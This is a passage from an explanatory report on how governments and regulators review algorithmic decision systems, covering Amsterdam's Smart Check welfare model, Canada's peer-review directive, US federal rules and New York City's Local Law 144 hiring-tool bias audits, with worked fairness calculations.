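The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none by the time it published. The county's 2024 review of research does not mention the ACLU's analysis. It lists the original paper by Cheng and colleagues among its references but does not discuss the finding that staff had reduced the tool's disparities. It also describes a study in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others gave mostly negative views of such tools, and says their concerns "did not appear justified".

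The county accepted that screeners needed to understand the tool better. It planned a new training module, feedback on their overrides, and perhaps several scores for different outcomes instead of one. The county had introduced the tool almost eight years earlier to improve child safety, and it now planned to evaluate the tool's effect on safety as well.

By 2023 the county was using version 3, which still included mental health diagnoses and criminal justice records. Neither Stanford evaluation covers version 3, because the data for the second end in March 2021, when the county was still using an earlier model. The county's website described the tool as in use in October 2026, but there appears to be no evaluation of it from 2025 or 2026.

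## Government systems reviewed before use: Amsterdam, Canada and the United States

Most reviewers of Allegheny County's screening tool examined it after staff had begun using it, when it was hard to separate the tool's effects from those of other changes. Amsterdam did much of the checking of its welfare model, Smart Check, before launch. The city then tried the model on real applicants for a few months in 2023 and abandoned it. Canada and the US federal government have gone further by making review a condition of using many of their own systems.

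Smart Check is unusually well documented because the city shared versions of the model and many of its results with journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports published their technical analysis as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

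### A model for choosing whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model that would eventually replace the caseworker's first check.

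The model's purpose was precise enough to test. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also wanted the model to outperform its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 input variables, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what had raised a score.

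The target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the model learned to predict it from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn the prejudices of earlier investigators. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data is likely to greatly overestimate how many applications need investigation.

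### Who approved it and who objected

The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which had a €35,000 contract, and all three approved.

The Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the experiment. City staff first showed it the plan in autumn 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age, but they stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

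The 3% figure is inconclusive, because Smart Check looked for errors of any kind and caseworkers already checked every application. But the council was asking whether the city should score applicants at all, which no one can answer by testing for bias. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea.

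### Bias before and after the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

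How biased the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse calculated several for the original version.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

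The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the third measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

That is a reasonable aim, but the measure can be equal for both groups while people who did nothing wrong are more likely to be flagged in one of them. Based on the last row of the table, about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. If the city had succeeded and the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 of every 100 people in each group, the chance of being flagged despite having done nothing wrong would have been 26% for a Dutch applicant and 34% for a non-Dutch applicant.

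To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. The model had learned a link between a migration background and a faulty application even though nationality was not one of its inputs, and the new weights weakened that link.

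After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags, the measure the city had chosen. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, so men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants (third row of the table) grew substantially, as did a gap between parents and other applicants that the city had never looked for.

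Some of this was unavoidable, because the groups differed in how often their applications needed investigating. Lighthouse compares correcting one measure at the expense of another to whack-a-mole.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, told officials in a letter that equal results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to detect.

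### The live pilot

The city then piloted the corrected model on real applications. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, gives April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. An investigator still had to confirm that each flagged case deserved a full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on benefits.

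Smart Check failed at its main purpose. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the share of flagged applications that needed investigating barely changed. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The system probably flagged too many applications because its threshold of 0.56 was too low, as Lighthouse concluded. This fits with the training data, in which problems were far more common than in real applications. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

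Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. A model that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. The real numbers may make chance more or less likely as an explanation, but a pilot of this size leaves a lot of room for doubt.

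De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, and conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. More testing would have given a firmer answer but could also have led to more wrongful investigations. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus Deloitte's fee. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this decision "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

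### What the journalists could verify

Lighthouse had asked for the documents in January 2023, before the pilot, and was surprised when the city complied at once, since in other investigations it had fought for more than a year. The city released the code but could not legally release applicants' records, so Lighthouse designed tests for the city to run. The city ran them on the model before and after the correction and returned totals for eight demographic splits.

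This arrangement let outsiders find the bias against parents without seeing anyone's file. They had to trust the city, which could have returned false numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of that, and the results largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. But the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the corrected model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The city would have avoided both problems by keeping an exact copy of the data and code behind each result.

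The public register is much less informative. Its entry for Smart Check, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but gives none of the pilot's results. The entry still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including that the model would select applications better than staff do and treat most groups more equally.

### Canada's peer-review rule

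Canada's federal government has had a *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board, since 2019. It applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit. The government has amended it several times, most recently on June 24, 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, those changes strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

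The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (updated in May 2026) describes the questionnaire that a department fills in first. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about the measures that reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level.

| Impact level | Score | Peer review |
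|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts and two independent reports |

If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a benefits system scores 90 of 169 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it at level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to level II. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a human had to make the final decision at level III but not at level II.

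The department answers these questions about its own system. If it doesn't know an answer, the government instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about risk, this can make a system look safer when the department knows less about it.

The peer reviewer is supposed to catch such errors. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, released in January 2025, the reviewer first checks the questionnaire against the evidence. If the answers need correcting, the review should pause until the department has dealt with them, because a different impact level could bring different requirements. *Complete the review checklist*, on the government's collaboration site GCcollab, includes the questions of whether any discrepancies point to a different level and whether that would change the peer review required.

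The reviewer then examines data, fairness, privacy, security, model development, risk management, governance, staff training and readiness for launch. The guide recommends access to the model "where possible", but the reviewer does not have to reproduce its results. The review is closer to checking the department's tests than to running new ones, so it might not reveal a bias the department never tested for, such as the bias against parents in Amsterdam's system.

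Reviewers can come from government, universities, civil society or private firms. The department chooses them, agrees the terms, checks them for conflicts of interest and pays any fee. The government advises departments to choose outside reviewers and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. But a reviewer from another federal department is acceptable, so the review need not be independent of the government as a whole.

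The report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department writes a response and presents it with the report to the senior official responsible for the programme. Before the system goes into use, the department must publish the full review, or a plain-language summary if it can justify withholding the review. It must also publish the final questionnaire results. Publishing its response to the reviewer is optional, so the public may not learn whether the department fixed the problems the reviewer found.

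The reviewer cannot block a launch. In the 2023 version of the directive, a level III system needed approval from the department's top civil servant, and a level IV system from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

#### Evidence of compliance

It is hard to tell how well departments follow the rule. By August 2024 they had published 22 impact assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). In November 2025 the government launched its first register of federal AI, which lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

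Comparing the two numbers would be misleading, because many systems on the register are experiments or don't make decisions about clients. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The fields they describe include a system's developer, users, data sources and status, but not its impact level or whether anyone had reviewed it. So a reader can't use those fields to tell which systems needed a peer review and whether they had one.

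Das and colleagues also found that the register contains little information about staff discretion, training or uncertainty in the systems' results. They argue that it makes AI look like a reliable tool rather than a way of making decisions that people might want to contest. The government called the register an early version and planned to consult the public in 2026 before replacing it.

### US federal agencies and New York City

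In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to implement these rules.

Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, whether the data and model are suitable, and possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also includes the costs, a plan for reassessment, the results of an independent review and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

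The independent reviewer can work for the same agency but must not have been directly involved in developing the system. This resembles validation inside a bank, although the memorandum describes the reviewer's standing in less detail than bank supervisors do. An employee who reports to the head of the programme could meet the requirement but still find it hard to recommend against a launch. Another advantage of Canada's rule is that it requires departments to publish at least a summary of the review.

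An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system only after determining in writing that meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB. The first ground makes sense if, for example, switching off a working safety system for months would be more dangerous than leaving it on. The second is easier to interpret broadly, and the officer who judges it is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

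Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt. An agency might therefore test a system like Smart Check on real people before the independent review.

New York City regulates private employers' hiring tools, but reviewing its own agencies' systems is a separate problem. Legislation from 2025 provides for an office of algorithmic accountability, and in 2026 the State Comptroller pointed out that the city relies on what agencies report about themselves. An agency can only report the problems it has looked for, so even a complete and honest report on Smart Check from Amsterdam's officials to such an office would not have mentioned parents.

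### Is review before use the cheapest kind?

The main argument for reviewing a system before launch is that nobody has lost a benefit because of it yet, the old procedure still works, and the organisation can still change the design or drop it. Amsterdam could end its pilot easily because it still had caseworkers who knew how to screen applications.

Faults that are found late can do great harm. The Dutch national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of people who received child care benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Michigan, the state falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Amsterdam spent roughly €535,000 on Smart Check, a small sum compared with the harm in these cases.

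One objection to reviewing systems before use is that some faults appear only in live use. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance during the early use of automated systems. Smart Check failed within months, even though it had passed its bias test and Deloitte and two data protection reviewers had approved it.

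But some of the model's faults could have been found without a live pilot. Anyone who compared the training data with the caseworkers' records could have seen that their rates of problem cases were far apart, and asked whether the threshold still made sense. Testing the model on parents required only a decision to do so. Even the reversal of the bias might have shown up if the city had run the corrected model silently on new applications, as it had done with the first version and as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis alert.

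A silent run can't show whether investigators will trust a flag too much, whether they will have time to check the extra cases, or whether applicants will change what they write on the form once they know how the scoring works. Only live use can answer those questions, so a government that reviews a system before launch should also plan a small pilot and decide in advance which results would end it. Amsterdam came close to this, since it had set out what the model needed to achieve, monitored the results and stopped when they were poor.

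Review just before launch also comes late in a project. Staff had been working on Smart Check for years when Amsterdam's elected city council heard about it in March 2023. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the council, felt that officials were informing the councillors rather than asking them. She and some colleagues also wondered what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to contact people in person. That question would have been easiest to raise in 2019, before anyone had built a model to review.

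## Hiring tools in New York City: a yearly bias audit required by law

An employer in New York City may not use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants unless an outside auditor has checked them for racial and sex bias within the past year. This is the main requirement of the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce on July 5, 2023. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) call the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

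Employers use these tools partly because they get so many applications. During the city's consultation on the rules, the hospital group NYU Langone reported receiving 368,536 applications in a year for 12,796 positions. Another commenter argued that people who glance at a CV for ten seconds are biased too, and that nobody audits them. This is a fair point, since Local Law 144 gives applicants figures about the software but none about the recruiters who would otherwise read their applications. Both comments appear on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page.

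### Tools, auditors and notices

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and defined its terms in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion, but only if the employer considers nothing besides the tool's output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

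The same software can need an audit at one company and not at another. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring tool. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%, so it needs an audit because the score counts more than any other factor. The second gives the score 40% and the interview 60%, so it needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule the interviewers.

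The law covers early screening as well as final decisions. It does not cover software that searches for people who have not applied, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

Auditors don't count as independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor may choose the auditor and pay for the audit. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. During the consultation, one person warned that auditing was becoming an unregulated industry.

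Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice includes instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to provide one.

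### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The audit is mostly arithmetic. A group's **selection rate** is the share of its applicants whom the employer moves forward after using the tool. Its **impact ratio** is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

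The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. Auditors don't have to look at age, disability or pregnancy.

Under the **four-fifths rule**, a guideline from 1978, US federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example are exactly at the threshold, so the tool doesn't breach the guideline. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". One weakness is that it doesn't account for the number of applicants. Even if the tool treated the sexes alike, with 100 men and 100 women a gap of 50 to 40 or larger, in either direction, would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If 5,000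 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women advanced, the gap could not plausibly be due to chance, but the ratio would be 0.9, well above the threshold.

Local Law 144 doesn't use the four-fifths rule or any other passing mark. Under this law, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish the result and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The law was meant to work through publicity, because applicants could avoid employers with biased tools and employers would want better ones.

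### Scores above the median

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates a **scoring rate**, the share of a group with scores above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

Employers rarely set their cutoff at the median score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the women's impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 16 men and four women. The selection rates are 16% and 4%, so the women's ratio is 0.25. The published audit would show no difference between men and women, although men were four times as likely to get an interview.

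Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores. Holistic AI, which later became one of the most frequent auditors under the law, warned the city in a January 2023 comment that its measure could give misleading results when scores fall into two clusters.

One of the department's examples shows how much the choice of groups matters. An employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Women have an impact ratio of 0.82, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. But only three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. These groups are too small to establish much by themselves, but an auditor who compared only men with women would have missed the disparity.

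### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no central collection of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for them on the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These covered 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only 11 auditors produced them.

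They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applications. Comparing the two figures overstates how many companies lack a required audit, because not all tracking software scores applicants and not all of these companies rely on scores in a way the law covers.

The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Employers also tended to replace the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so applicants couldn't see whether the results had changed.

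#### Pooled data

An auditor can combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum contribution, and the employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs.

Pooling makes sense for an employer with few applicants, whose own figures would be mostly noise, but it can hide what happens at any one company. Suppose employer A has 900 male and 900 female applicants and advances 450 of each. Employer B has 100 of each and advances 50 men and 20 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, so the women's ratio is 0.94. Employer B can post that figure even though its own ratio is 0.4.

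Readers often can't tell whether this has happened. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in different employers' audits, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted results from some of the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments. The law permits this, but an applicant who reads JetBlue's audit would reasonably assume that it describes JetBlue.

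#### Test data

An auditor may use test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The test data can come from anywhere, as long as the summary explains the source. The city has not defined "statistically significant." About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used real records, and the researchers couldn't identify the source in the remaining 9%.

In one case the auditor had generated the invented applicants' scores at random. Random scores are about the same on average for every group, so with enough applicants the impact ratios will tend towards 1, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Neither result is evidence about how the tool treats real people.

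#### Results and advertising

Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women. An audit can include up to 23 ratios, some for tiny groups, so a single low one is weak evidence of bias. In the department's example of a résumé screener, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789 because the employer selected seven of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids such misleading figures, but it also means that audits often give no figure for Indigenous applicants.

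Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison when calculating impact ratios. As a result, 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. They also couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits, but the law doesn't require that information.

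Some companies made strong claims about these results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor announced that tools had "passed", even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The law sets no standard for passing, so the auditor was applying its own.

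### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and employers don't always ask. Some demographic data were missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were.

Leaving out people with missing demographic data can turn a failure into a pass. If the tool in the example with 100 men and 100 women also assessed 20 people whose sex nobody recorded, the published ratio for women would still be 0.8, but the true ratio would depend on the sex of those 20 people and how they did.

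| The 20 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| All women, all selected | 60 of 120 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Ten women, none selected; ten men, five selected | 40 of 110 (36%) | 0.73 |
| All women, none selected | 40 of 120 (33%) | 0.67 |

The men's rate is 50% in every row. A single unknown applicant would matter, since one more rejected woman would lower the ratio to 0.79.

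Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real audits. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate must be between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). They divided both limits by the published rate of the most selected group. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lower limit was below 0.8.

This is a worst case, because it assigns every unknown applicant to one group and assumes the tool rejected all of them. The researchers acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share with a lower limit below 0.8 fell to 28%. Both figures show how often the published audit can't rule out a ratio below 0.8, not how many tools are biased.

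In the department's résumé example, the employer selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. If only 22 of them were Black applicants whom the employer rejected, the ratio would drop below 0.8.

When an applicant's race or sex is missing, auditors may not guess it or use software to infer it. The ban is reasonable because names are an unreliable guide to race, but it leaves auditors with few options. Gerchick and colleagues suggest publishing the range of possible values for each ratio, along with the selection rate of applicants whose data is missing. If the tool selects 45% of people who gave their race and 20% of those who didn't, the auditor has good reason to find out more about the second group.

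### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as a job seeker might. Each spent up to half an hour per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Across 391 employers, Wright and colleagues confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

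An outsider can't tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a visible audit were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and give several possible explanations. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its use falls outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have hidden the audit deep in its website, or kept the results private. Some of these would be breaches and others would not.

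They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

The published audits are probably not typical. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a related study, people at auditing firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

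A company can save money by withholding a bad result. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the applicant's lawyers. Since the law has no passing mark, a company that publishes poor results can comply fully and still be worse off than one that withholds them.

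### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department mostly waited for complaints. State auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Few applicants would have known to call, since those who were rejected usually couldn't tell whether the law covered the software.

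The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. In the same audits, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody had fully investigated the potential violations, but the gap between the two counts suggests that the department's review was superficial. Researchers and campaigners had found the 32 companies because those companies had published something, so neither review covered companies that had published nothing.

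The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is not very reassuring, because the department had missed most of the potential violations it could have seen. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

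Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits and conducted those behind about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. Timko and Schmidt's account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

There is little sign that the rules have changed since. In late August 2026 the city's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment or penalty and still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees but adds no auditing rule.

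WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now.

### Earlier audits of pymetrics and HireVue

Two vendors had commissioned audits before the city passed its law. One of them, pymetrics, assessed applicants with short computer games and paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine its software. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit.

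The researchers had access to the source code, though Local Law 144 does not require this. They checked whether pymetrics' software correctly tested each model against the four-fifths rule before a client used it, and whether staff could bypass the test by accident or on purpose. They concluded that the software did what the company said it did. Their agreement with pymetrics let them publish their findings, but four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. They did not examine whether the games identified people who would be good at the job.

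HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm. The firm's audit covered one use of HireVue's products, its ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. In January 2021 HireVue announced the auditor's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In the same announcement it said it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, a practice critics had attacked for years. Readers had to accept restrictive terms to download the audit report. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that HireVue had presented a narrow audit as if it supported much broader claims.

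The city's law fixed some of these problems. The vendor can no longer choose which groups to compare or put the summary behind a download agreement, and everyone has to report the same kinds of ratios. But an auditor can do the whole job under Local Law 144 with a spreadsheet of applicants and outcomes, without the access to the software's workings that the pymetrics researchers had.

### Does the score predict who will do the job well?

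An auditor can complete the legal audit without asking any of the four main questions about a model. The employer need not state the tool's **purpose**, meaning what it is supposed to improve. The notice to applicants names the characteristics the tool assesses, but the auditor need not examine the input or target **variables**. A tool trained to predict which applicants past managers hired would learn those managers' preferences, and the audit would reveal this only if those preferences affected the ratios. The auditor can also ignore the tool's **intended use**, including the job, the employer's threshold and what recruiters do with the score.

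The most serious omission is in the **methods**, because the rule doesn't require anyone to check whether people with high scores do the job better. A tool that scored applicants at random would probably get excellent impact ratios, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. In the department's "culture fit" example, an auditor can calculate every ratio without knowing what culture fit means or whether it has anything to do with the work.

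A hiring test can also have a low impact ratio and still measure something the job demands. A fire department's test of whether applicants can carry a heavy hose upstairs may do so for women. Federal civil rights law lets an employer defend a test with unequal results if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the part of federal law that makes employers answer that question. If federal agencies stop enforcing it, New York's audit is no substitute, because it doesn't require employers to show that a tool is related to the job.

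A reviewer could test this much as a bank tests its loan model. Suppose an employer scores all its applicants but hires 200 without looking at the scores, and 100 of them turn out to have scored above the median and 100 below. A year later, supervisors rate 62 of the high scorers and 60 of the low scorers as good at the job. A gap of two people could easily be chance, so the employer has no evidence that the tool works, even if its impact ratios are all above 0.9.

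The test takes a year and requires an employer willing to hire some people with low scores. An employer already using the tool has a harder problem because, like the bank, it has no results for the people it turned away. Supervisors' ratings are only a proxy for good work and may be biased, so the reviewer should also look at measures that depend less on their opinion, such as sales or error rates. Local Law 144 requires none of this, although a 2026 city bill on validating AI models would go further.

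## European Union rules: assessment before sale and yearly audits of large platforms

Two European Union laws require reviews of AI at different points in a system's life. The AI Act requires a "high-risk" system to be assessed before it is sold or put into use, though developers can do most of these assessments themselves. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines, requires the largest services to hire an outside auditor every year. These audits begin only after a service has tens of millions of users.

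### Intended purpose and the technical file

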